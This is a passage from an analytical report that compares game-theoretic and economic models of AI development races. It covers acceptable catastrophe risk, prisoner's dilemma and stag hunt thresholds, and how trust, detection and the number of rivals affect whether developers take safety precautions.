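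Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases his argument on longer lives and counts only people already alive. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it now would raise their life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any p below 97%. He compares this to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, launching it would, by his formula, raise life expectancy at any risk below about 33% (own arithmetic).

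### Having AI later instead of never

These limits, from 1.9% to 97%, all come from comparing risky AI with no AI, so they apply directly to a race only if "precaution" means never building the system. If careful developers also build it, but later, the risk worth taking to avoid the delay is much smaller.

We can calculate it by changing the alternative in each model from "never" to "one year later, without the danger". One year is the delay in the earlier example of a two-year race that takes three years with precautions.

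| Assumptions | Acceptable risk if the alternative is never | Acceptable risk if the alternative is one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, risk aversion near 1 | 35% | 0.7% |
| Jones, risk aversion 2 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Jones, risk aversion 2, death rate halved | 29% | 0.6% |
| Bostrom, 60 years of life after launch | 33% | 0.8% |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life after launch | 97% | 2.4% |

*The last column and the 33% are own arithmetic from the two authors' formulas, without discounting in Bostrom's case.*

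So even on Bostrom's assumptions, existing people gain from a one-year delay that removes a 3% risk. This makes the dispute about all-safe much narrower than it appears from the headline figures, but the dispute remains because the loss from waiting grows differently in the two models. For a ten-year delay, the acceptable risk is 1.6% on Jones's assumptions with a risk aversion of 2, but about 21% on Bostrom's with 1,400 years of life, since more than a fifth of the people he counts would die while waiting (own arithmetic).

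Precautions may also leave some of the danger in place. With the longest life expectancy Bostrom considers, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20% to 18% or less (own arithmetic). In his own calculations, the risk falls gradually as safety research advances, and the best choice is mostly to launch at once when the initial risk is low and to wait a few years at most when it is higher. The best wait is longest at intermediate rates of safety progress, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and a short wait removes most of the danger when it is very fast. For many settings, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

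*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to allow for pauses. In an August 2025 correction, Houlden reported that an error in his code had stopped it from finding the best answer, and that a pause is optimal in some settings once the error is fixed. Jones had noted that it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer reduce the danger.

### Objections to counting only existing people

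In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, who were central to his earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges the omission in a note at the top of the forum version. He writes that he set that analysis aside for length and might never do it, and that other factors matter for deciding the best timeline overall.

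Counting future people generally strengthens the case for precautions, because they would lose far more from extinction than from a short delay. In an apparent exception, Jones finds that the acceptable risk rises above 90% when he gives the future more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, because longer lives then benefit a vast number of future people. But this again compares AI with no AI. With the same low discounting, infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk for avoiding a one-year delay is about 0.5% (own arithmetic).

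Häggström also doubts that maximising life expectancy reflects what people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and he argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. His guess is untested, but the argument for consent doesn't depend on it, since developers would be choosing a risk for billions of people who have no say in the race.

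Expected values also don't show how the deaths in a disaster are distributed. Jones treats a certain loss of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people see a difference, and that accounting for it could lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom's basic comparison would also favor a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the remaining 4% another 1,400 years each, because average remaining life would be 56 years instead of 40 (own arithmetic).

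### Learning before adopting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) adds the possibility of learning about the danger while waiting. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back.

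In their main example, the initial probability that the technology is disastrous is 20%, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Twenty years without a disaster lower the probability to about 8%, and forty years lower it to about 3% (own arithmetic). Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up as it grows more confident that the technology is safe. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

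Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage and that faster future growth makes a short delay less important. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because people in his model die while they wait. Acemoglu and Lensman model a single household that lives forever, so postponing a benefit only reduces its present value. The long adoption times in their model also depend on society learning at the same rate whether or not it uses the technology. They acknowledge that early trials in a few sectors could be worthwhile if people learn about the danger mainly through use.

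Their comparison of firms with society is more relevant to a race. Firms adopt too early because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. In one example, a sector whose use of the technology would do damage worth four times its output behaves as if the damage were only twice its output. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order, because something very harmful to the public, such as disinformation on social media, may be profitable for the firms that spread it.

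### What racing does to the gains from growth

These models calculate how fast a society should go if it can choose its speed. Currie puts two competing teams into Jones's first model, with the same 10% growth and 1% danger per unit of AI use and a risk aversion of 1. The best choice for society is 40 units, which raises consumption 55-fold and leaves a 67% chance of survival.

Suppose the loser would get 30% less than the winner and the leader has only half the head start it needs to choose that level safely. The leader then uses 139 units to keep the laggard from overtaking. Consumption rises about a million-fold if humanity survives, but the chance of survival is only 25%, compared with 67% at the best level. (The draft prints these chances as 0.25% and 0.67%, but its formula gives 25% and 67%.) Average wellbeing is 4.9, compared with 6.7 at the best level and 6 without any AI. Everyone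 is therefore worse off than if nobody had built AI, even though it would have been worth its risks at the right speed.

In this model, higher growth makes racing less intense. Both teams expect to be rich whoever wins, so they care less about the winner's larger share and more about surviving to enjoy their own. Currie doubts that this would reassure real rivals. He finds it hard to imagine the United States persuading China not to race by promising enough growth for everyone, and expects the rising danger of each further step to do more to deter a team that is behind. In his model, a more dangerous technology can even produce a better outcome, but only if the teams recognise the danger and so become more reluctant to race.

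## Whether a developer would comply if its rivals did

All-safe is an equilibrium if taking precautions is a developer's best reply to a careful rival, and none-safe is an equilibrium if skipping them is a best reply to a careless one.

### Four types of game

| Game | Best reply to a careful rival | Best reply to a careless rival | Better for both | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Skip precautions | Skip precautions | All-safe | None-safe only |
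| Stag hunt | Take precautions | Skip precautions | All-safe | Both |
| Harmony | Take precautions | Take precautions | All-safe | All-safe only |
| Deadlock | Skip precautions | Skip precautions | None-safe | None-safe only |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, both developers prefer all-safe to none-safe, but neither will stick to it. In a *stag hunt*, both also prefer all-safe, but each does best by doing what the other does, so all-safe holds if each expects the other to comply and none-safe holds if each expects the opposite. In *harmony*, each developer does best by taking precautions whatever its rival does, so they need no agreement. In *deadlock*, both developers prefer none-safe to all-safe, so they have no reason to agree on precautions.

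The same race can be any of the four types, depending on the probability of disaster. By this report's own calculation, the nine-round race with a prize of 100 is a deadlock when that probability is below 0.13, a prisoner's dilemma from 0.13 to 0.51, a stag hunt from 0.51 to 0.92, and harmony above 0.92. Classifying a race therefore requires estimates of both its payoffs and its probability of disaster.

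The developers' behaviour doesn't settle the matter either, because none-safe is an equilibrium in three of the four types. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace imagines champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the prizes give them no reason to. She argues that AI developers can likewise be racing although going fast isn't clearly good for them, even selfishly.

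### Building or refraining

The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vaughn Papenhausen, August 2026) analyses a race in which the only precaution is not to build a superintelligence. If neither side builds one, both get 0. If either does, the winner gains v and the loser loses v, unless the winner loses control of its system. In that case, which has probability p, both sides lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system matters.

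| Outcome for one side | Average payoff | p = 0.05 | p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1 − p)v − pD | 5 | −10 |
| It refrains and the rival builds | −(1 − p)v − pD | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −pD | −4.5 | −18 |

*The last two columns use v = 10 and D = 90 (own arithmetic).*

If the rival refrains, building alone is worse than refraining when (1 − p)v − pD is below zero, which means

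p > v/(v + D).

Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium once p exceeds 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, or once p exceeds 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Mutual building is also an equilibrium, because a side whose rival builds always gains (1 − p)v by building too. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

Papenhausen wrote the post partly to answer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence can't work for AI unless the danger is well above 50%. Ash reasoned that building a superintelligence, unlike building a nuclear weapon, is the same act as using it, so the loser can't retaliate. The formula gives a threshold of 50% only when D equals v, meaning disaster is no worse than losing. Papenhausen considers even a ratio of D to v of nine conservative, since disaster means a complete loss of human control and probably extinction.

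One reader of the post objected that a leader who expects AI to cure ageing might value winning far more highly. Such a leader could put v close to D, which would bring the threshold back towards 50%. Papenhausen replied that government decision-makers don't currently think about life extension in this context, though company heads might. The ratio of v to D is a judgement about the decision-makers and can't be derived from the game.

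### Why fear of losing leaves the threshold alone

Suppose the harm from losing is L instead of v. L can be very large, because a country may dread being dominated by its rival's AI. But L doesn't affect the threshold, which comes from comparing a side's two options when its rival refrains. The side can't lose in either case, because if it also refrains there is no race, and if it builds alone it has no competitor. The only possible outcomes are the status quo, victory and disaster.

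The more a country fears losing, the worse off it is if its rival cheats. This fear makes it want more assurance before it complies, but gives it no reason to break an agreement it expects the other side to keep. Papenhausen concludes that in a stag hunt, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply, and that the hard part is verification.

A small L can produce a deadlock. If both build, each side averages (1 − p)(v − L)/2 − pD, which is positive when

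p < (v − L)/(v − L + 2D).

If winning is worth 10 (v), a disaster does 90 in damage (D) and losing costs nothing, both sides prefer mutual building to mutual restraint when the risk of disaster is below about 5%. This is a deadlock. The game is a prisoner's dilemma from 5% to 10% and a stag hunt above 10%. A deadlock can also be one-sided. If losing is as bad as winning is good, but one side has a 75% chance of winning, that side prefers mutual building below about 5%, while its rival never does (own arithmetic).

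In the basic game, harmony arises only at p = 1, because a second builder adds no danger. Papenhausen notes in the comments that this changes if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. If each system built independently causes one with probability p, joining a race raises the total danger. Once p exceeds v/D, refraining is then the best reply even to a rival that builds. If D is nine times v, that threshold is 11%, so the game is a stag hunt only when p is between 10% and 11% (own arithmetic). Above 11%, neither developer needs to trust the other.

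### The argument from breakout

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against expecting restraint to last. In a 2024 passage quoted in the LessWrong post, he calls the hope of an international safety treaty fanciful. He argues that governments that understand AI well enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. In a tight race, he says, any agreement would be extremely unstable because "breakout" is too easy. Either side could race ahead through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and gain a decisive advantage.

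Aschenbrenner mentions both the incentive to break out and the fear that others will act on it, which lead to different games. If a country would break out even while its rival complied, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it would break out only because it fears its rival will, the race is a stag hunt, and convincing evidence that the rival is complying would remove its reason to break out. An easy breakout makes that evidence harder to get, but it makes breaking out attractive in itself only if (1 − p)v exceeds pD. The incentive Aschenbrenner describes therefore requires a fairly good chance that the winner will control what it has built.

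The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to v, so his claim that governments will notice the stakes and the danger together matters less than it seems to. The threshold stays at 10% if officials raise their estimates of both in the same proportion, and rises to 18% if they double only their estimate of v (own arithmetic).

Several authors doubt that v is as large as Aschenbrenner supposes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that he seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war by China. The United States would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow it, without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise argue that supporters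 of racing overestimate what the winner would gain and underestimate the risks.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions that usually motivate racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because a rival facing such an advantage has reason to go to war. They also cite the risks of losing control of the AI and damaging liberal democracy. They call the result a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who counts the military advantage as a benefit of winning but ignores how the rival would react. It is weaker against someone who thinks the leader could win before its rival noticed.

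### When careful developers also finish

The RAND study by Abraham and colleagues gives fear of losing a much larger role. In their model, the country that builds artificial general intelligence first gets F and the other gets G. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful one still has a chance x of being first, where x is below one half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them K, which covers misuse, loss of control and war. (The study's own letters for F, G and K are A, B and c.)

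| Outcome for one country | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Both careful | (F + G)/2 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)F + xG − K |
| It is careful and the rival accelerates | xF + (1 − x)G − K |
| Both accelerate | (F + G)/2 − K |

All-safe is always better than none-safe, by K. Against a careful rival, accelerating improves a country's chance of being first by ½ − x, and being first is worth F − G more than being second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

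(½ − x)(F − G) > K,

and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if K is larger. Against a rival that accelerates, the country suffers K whatever it does, so it accelerates too. The report's title therefore describes only one of the two cases it contains.

Suppose F is 100, G is 40 and x is 0.25. Accelerating alone is then worth 15 before counting the danger, so the game is a stag hunt if K is 20. If being second becomes worth nothing, accelerating alone is worth 25, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma at the same K (own arithmetic). Fear of losing changes the threshold here because a country can still lose when both are careful, and going faster reduces that risk. This differs from the build-or-refrain game, where mutual restraint removed the risk of losing.

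The two models differ mainly in what a careful developer does. A treaty that stops both sides from building superintelligence resembles Papenhausen's game, and a country's fear of losing gives it no reason to break the treaty. Rules that slow both sides down while the race continues resemble RAND's game, and a country has more reason to break them the more it fears coming second. Both models assume that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. In the example with G at 40, if the second country's acceleration added another 20 to the danger, the race would be a harmony game, because accelerating in reply would gain 15 and lose 20 (own arithmetic).

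*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a pause that makes development safe, after which one country still wins. Racing improves a country's chances of winning but brings a 15% risk that it loses control if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the benefit reaches the loser. The harm from a disaster can exceed 1 by any amount.

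The formulas in the paper's appendix imply that, of two equal countries, each will pause if its rival does once disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and will pause even if its rival races once that ratio reaches 8.9. These thresholds assume that defeat is worth nothing and that there is little uncertainty about what winning requires. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the first threshold, a stag hunt between the two and harmony above the second. If the loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9 (own arithmetic). Sharing the benefits of AI can therefore make a pause easier to keep, even if the rivals trust each other no more than before.

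The paper also covers unequal rivals, whose best replies may differ. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time at equal speed and losing is worth nothing. If the harm from a disaster is between about 1 and 3.7 (this report's calculation), the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard still races. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. The four types don't cover it because they apply only when both players have the same preferences.

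These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk, which the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers about several kinds of bad outcome. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

### The compliance threshold when the prize dominates

Careful developers also stay in the race in Han and colleagues' model. The *compliance threshold* is the disaster probability above which a developer does best by taking precautions when its rival takes them. When the prize dominates, a careful developer facing a careful rival averages B/(2W) per round, while a careless one would average sB/W if it avoided disaster. Complying is better when

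B/(2W) > (1 − p)sB/W, or p > 1 − 1/(2s).

For s = 1.5, the compliance threshold is 0.67, compared with a collective threshold of 0.33. The thresholds differ because two careless developers still split the prize, so speed raises each one's payoff by only 50%. A lone careless developer gets the whole prize sooner, so its payoff is three times what it would be if both were careful. Between the two thresholds, both developers prefer that both be careful, but each would stop taking precautions if its rival took them.

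If careless development is twice as fast as careful development, rather than one and a half times as fast, the compliance threshold rises to 0.75. If the prize counts only once, the threshold is 0.50 regardless of speed, because a developer that goes faster gets the whole prize instead of half. The collective threshold then falls almost to zero, so the prisoner's dilemma covers a wider range than before (own arithmetic).

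None-safe is an equilibrium on both sides of the compliance threshold. A lone careful developer finishes too late to win any of the prize and earns only its market income, which in the 100-round example is 0.6 per round after paying for precautions. A careless developer facing a careless rival averages 77 per round before accounting for the risk of disaster, so being careful alone is better only if the probability of disaster is above 0.99 (own arithmetic). Above the compliance threshold, the race is therefore a stag hunt at nearly every realistic level of danger, and all-safe isn't guaranteed.

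| Race | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds, prize of 10,000 divided by rounds | Below 0.34 | 0.34–0.67 | 0.67–0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Nine rounds, prize of 100 counted once | Below 0.13 | 0.13–0.51 | 0.51–0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Very long race, prize negligible | Below 0.50 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.58–0.70 | Above 0.70 |

*Disaster probabilities for each type of game, with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection (own arithmetic).*

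The prisoner's dilemma almost disappears in the very long race. A developer that skips precautions while its rival takes them raises its market share only from 50% to 60%, so it has much less to gain than when the winner takes the whole prize. The careful developer also loses less, because it keeps 40% of the market.

Detection can even push the compliance threshold below the collective one. If the chance of detection is 0.5 per round in the very long race, a developer complies alongside a careful rival once p exceeds 0.17, while all-safe is better for the pair only above 0.33. Precautions are also the best reply to a careless rival, since the careful firm gets the whole market whenever customers reject the other's product. All-safe is therefore the only equilibrium for probabilities between 0.17 and 0.33, although both developers would earn more under none-safe (own arithmetic). Abraham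 and colleagues mention this reversed prisoner's dilemma and consider it implausible for general intelligence. It is easier to imagine for ordinary products under strict inspection.

The compliance threshold stays the same if a disaster also ruins careful rivals. A developer deciding whether to skip precautions weighs only the chance of its own ruin, which is p in either case. The harm to its rival strengthens the case for a common rule but gives the developer no more reason to follow it.

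### Five factors that favour compliance

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety. One concerns its beliefs about its rival, and the other four each correspond to one of the four payoffs. A company cooperates if its average payoff from doing so is higher, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. Let t be that probability, which they call trust. Cooperation is rational when

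t × (all-safe) + (1 − t) × (careful alone) > t × (careless alone) + (1 − t) × (none-safe).

The nine-round race at p = 0.6 is a stag hunt. A developer that complies gets a payoff of 59 if its rival also complies and 5 if it doesn't, while a developer that doesn't comply gets 49 and 27 in the same two cases. Complying therefore gains a developer about 10 if its rival complies and loses it about 22 otherwise, so it should comply only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will.

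| Factor | What changes | Confidence needed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer becomes more confident in its rival | 68% |
| Shared upside | All-safe pays 5 more | 59% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone pays 5 more | 62% |
| Low advantage | Being careless alone pays 5 less | 59% |
| Shared downside | None-safe pays 5 less | 62% |

*Confidence needed in the nine-round race at p = 0.6 (own arithmetic).*

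High trust helps the developer meet the requirement without changing it, while the other four factors lower the requirement itself. (A footnote in the paper reverses the direction of change for exposure and advantage, but the main text has them right.) The factors also affect one another. A company that sees its rival's incentives improve has more reason to trust it, and if one company visibly becomes more trusting, the other should too. Distrust spreads in the same way.

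At p = 0.4, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help because a developer gains about 14 by cheating even when it is certain its rival will comply. All-safe becomes an equilibrium only if shared upside rises or advantage falls by more than that amount. Reducing exposure or making none-safe worse wouldn't make all-safe an equilibrium, because neither changes what a developer gets when its rival is careful. Askell and colleagues note more generally that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of the changes that solve a stag hunt would work in a prisoner's dilemma.

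Customers who pay more for safe products raise the payoff from taking precautions, whether or not the rival takes them. Existing liability and regulation reduce the payoff from skipping them. A close contest increases the advantage from cheating, and hostility between rivals increases exposure because losing to an enemy is worse.

Fear of losing therefore does affect the build-or-refrain game, because it raises how confident a side must be that its rival will refrain. With v at 10, D at 90 and p at 0.2, a side should refrain if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. If the harm from losing is 30 instead of 10, it needs to be 62% confident, although the threshold for mutual restraint is still 10% (own arithmetic).

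## Which outcome developers settle into, and what more rivals change

When all-safe and none-safe are both equilibria, each developer does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. To predict the outcome, we need an account of how those expectations form. Han and colleagues use *evolutionary game theory*, in which players copy others who earn more instead of working out a best reply. The theory predicts which choice spreads.

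### How imitation selects an outcome

Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers. Each follows a fixed strategy, such as always taking precautions, and its payoff is its average from two-developer races against the others. Every so often, one developer compares its payoff with that of another and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βD)),

where D is how much more the other one earns and β is how strongly payoffs guide the choice. With β at 0.1, their usual value, a developer has a 73% chance of copying another that earns 10 more per round and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 10 less.

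Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume this happens so rarely that a new strategy has either died out or spread to everyone before the next one appears. The population is therefore nearly always all careful or all careless. Carefulness is *risk-dominant* if a single careful developer is more likely to convert a careless population than a single careless developer is to convert a careful one. The population then spends more time careful over the long run.

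On the way from one extreme to the other, the population passes through every mix of careful and careless developers. Averaged over all of these mixes, a developer meets the two kinds of rival about equally often. Carefulness is therefore risk-dominant if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to do either:

(all-safe) + (careful alone) > (careless alone) + (none-safe).

Risk dominance can also be expressed as how confident a developer must be that its rival will comply before it complies itself. In a stag hunt, carefulness is risk-dominant if the developer needs less than 50% confidence. The nine-round race at p = 0.6 required 68%, so carelessness is risk-dominant there, although both developers would earn more if both complied.

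### The short race and its three zones

When the prize dominates, two careful developers average B/(2W) each per round, and one that is careful alone gets almost nothing. A lone careless developer averages (1 − p)sB/W, and two careless ones average (1 − p)sB/(2W) each. Carefulness is risk-dominant when

B/(2W) > (1 − p) × 3sB/(2W), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 appears because a careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a careless one, which adds up to three halves. A careful developer wins half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. For s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.78.

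Han and colleagues combine this threshold with the collective one to divide short races into three zones. In the "innovation zone", developers as a group do better when all are careless, and carelessness spreads. In the "dilemma zone", they do better when all are safe, but carelessness spreads. In the "compliance zone", they do better when all are safe, and carefulness spreads.

| Disaster probability | Better for the pair | Equilibrium | What spreads | Zone |
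|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | None-safe | None-safe | Carelessness | Innovation |
| 0.33–0.67 | All-safe | None-safe | Carelessness | Dilemma |
| 0.67–0.78 | All-safe | Both | Carelessness | Dilemma |
| Above 0.78 | All-safe | Both, until p is almost 1 | Carefulness | Compliance |

*Short race with s = 1.5. The split of the dilemma zone at 0.67 is own arithmetic.*

In their simulations of a 100-round race, developers settle into carelessness when p is 0.6 and carefulness when p is 0.9. They conclude that regulators should enforce precautions only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone, developers would take precautions anyway, and in the innovation zone, enforcement would make them worse off.

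Within the dilemma zone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 0.67, so a regulator has to change the payoffs. Between 0.67 and 0.78 it is a stag hunt, so reassurance could be enough.

If the prize counts only once, the innovation zone nearly disappears, and the risk-dominance threshold becomes 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, regardless of the speed factor (own arithmetic).

### Developers that retaliate

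Some developers might take precautions in the first round and then copy whatever their rival did in the round before. Han and colleagues include this strategy, which game theorists call tit-for-tat. We can call a developer that uses it a *reciprocator*.

Reciprocators don't change the threshold in a short race. A careless rival gains a lead in the first round, and a reciprocator that then becomes careless only matches its speed. The rival stays ahead and wins the whole prize, so the retaliation barely harms it.

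Retaliation works much better in a very long race, where market income is what matters. A careless developer can take market share from a reciprocator for only one round, after which they split the market equally. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, two reciprocators earn 1 each per round, while a reciprocator facing a careless rival earns about 2. The careless developer averages 2(1 − p) against either type. Reciprocators are risk-dominant when

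1 + 2 > 2(1 − p) + 2(1 − p), or p > 0.25.

However, p must be above 0.50 for developers to earn more when all of them take precautions than when none do. When p is between 0.25 and 0.50, developers settle into taking precautions although they would earn more on average if nobody did. This reverses the usual dilemma, and Han and colleagues suggest that regulators promote risk-taking in such cases, for instance by monitoring developers less.

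That advice depends on a questionable payoff assumption. A reciprocator facing a careless rival skips precautions in every round but the first, yet Han and colleagues give it no chance of disaster, even though their own rule makes risk proportional to how often a developer skips precautions. If the reciprocator faces the same risk as its rival, it averages 2(1 − p) instead of 2, its threshold rises to 0.50 (own arithmetic), and the reversed dilemma disappears. Han and colleagues find that the dilemma also disappears when a disaster ruins both developers.

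Without reciprocators, this example has no reversed dilemma. Developers that always take precautions are risk-dominant against careless ones only above 0.64, so the long race has an ordinary dilemma between 0.50 and 0.64.

Strong detection can produce a reversed dilemma without any reciprocators, as in the earlier example with d at 0.5. Harm to outsiders can remove that dilemma. In the example without detection, if a disaster would harm them by as much as the whole market is worth, 4 per round, all-safe is better for society once the disaster risk exceeds 0.25 instead of 0.50 (own arithmetic). Encouraging carelessness at risks between those values would harm society.

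### More than two developers

With N developers in a short race, a careful one wins a share of the prize only if all the others are careful too. Its share is then B/N. A careless one splits the prize with any other careless developers, so it gets all of it if it is the only one, half if there are two, and so on down to 1/N. Adding up these cases gives H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Carefulness is risk-dominant when

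B/(NW) > (1 − p)sB × H_N/W, or p > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s).

For two developers, H_N is 1.5 and N × H_N is 3, which gives the earlier formula. For five developers, H_N is about 2.28 and N × H_N is about 11.4, so the threshold for s = 1.5 is 0.94.

| Developers | Collective threshold | Compliance threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
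| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

*Short race with s = 1.5. The compliance thresholds and the rows for 3 and 10 developers are own arithmetic.*

Adding developers makes the all-safe outcome harder to reach but no less desirable. Each careful developer gets a smaller share of the prize, while a lone careless one still gets all of it, so the compliance threshold rises. Developers also find it harder to trust that everyone will comply, because a single careless rival would win the race. If rivals choose independently, a developer has to be about 84% sure of each of its four rivals to be 50% sure that all four will comply (own arithmetic).

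In a very long race, Han and colleagues find that a larger group widens the reversed dilemma instead. The threshold for reciprocators is c/b for any number of developers, N, while the collective threshold is Nc/b. With b = 6 and c = 1, the reversed dilemma runs from 0.17 to 0.33 for two developers and from 0.17 to 0.83 for five (own arithmetic). The reversed dilemma again disappears if reciprocators face the risk of their own careless rounds.

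### When more rivals make a race safer

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that recklessness is usually worst with two competitors and declines as more join. Each player in his model chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone, so the danger depends only on the most reckless player.

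A player that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. So in any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some fear catastrophe far more than others. The player that most wants to win determines how strict these restrictions can be. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, the last player should too, so full recklessness is always an equilibrium.

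With N players, the gain from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The gain shrinks because being slightly stronger rarely changes who wins in a large field. The expected loss from loosening restrictions also falls as N grows, because each player has a smaller expected prize to lose, but it falls less if players care mainly about avoiding the catastrophe. Two is the worst number of players under Polborn's formula as long as the keenest player values winning less than it fears catastrophe. If that player values winning five times as much as it fears catastrophe, three players are worse than two (own arithmetic).

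Polborn's conclusion about larger groups differs from that of Han and colleagues because they consider advantages of different sizes. In Polborn's model, a player's chance of winning is its competitive weight divided by the total weight of all players. If all players start with equal weight, one that doubles its weight raises its chance by 17 percentage points against one rival and by 13 against four. If it multiplies its weight by ten, the gains are 41 and 51 points (own arithmetic). Adding rivals therefore makes a small advantage worth less and a decisive one worth more. In Han and colleagues' short race, skipping precautions is always decisive. So to predict how another competitor would affect a real race, we need to know whether cutting corners gives a company a slight edge or wins it the race.

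In Polborn's model, a player loses nothing directly by showing restraint, and a newcomer doesn't reduce anyone's resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so the industry moves faster and the risk of catastrophe rises.

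They also find a critical market size. In smaller markets, a firm expects to gain from achieving general intelligence, but in larger ones, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. Dziuda explains why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. In Papenhausen's game, too, staying out while others build doesn't protect a developer from catastrophe.

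More resources per firm always bring general intelligence sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can make a race with few firms safer because the firms can then spend more on safety as well as on capability. A merger or a budget increase could therefore reduce the danger, even though each gives a developer more resources for the race.

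These findings don't contradict Polborn's earlier ones, because the two models vary different conditions. When small advantages rarely decide the winner, a new competitor that brings its own resources may give each developer less reason to loosen its restrictions. If the competitor instead takes staff and computing power from existing developers, each has less to use for safety while trying to keep up.

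### One game through every threshold

In the nine-round game used by Fernández Domingos and Han, the outcome depends on which range the disaster probability p falls in. Two careful players average 59 each, and two careless players average 68(1 − p) each. When a careless player faces a careful one, the careless player averages 121.6(1 − p) and the careful one gets 5.4. Comparing these payoffs gives four thresholds for p.

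| Comparison | Threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 59 > 68(1 − p) | 0.13 | All-safe is collectively better |
| 59 > 121.6(1 − p) | 0.51 | All-safe is an equilibrium |
| 59 + 5.4 > (121.6 + 68)(1 − p) | 0.66 | Carefulness is risk-dominant |
| 5.4 > 68(1 − p) | 0.92 | All-safe is the only equilibrium |

*Thresholds for players who are always careful or always careless. The third is own arithmetic.*

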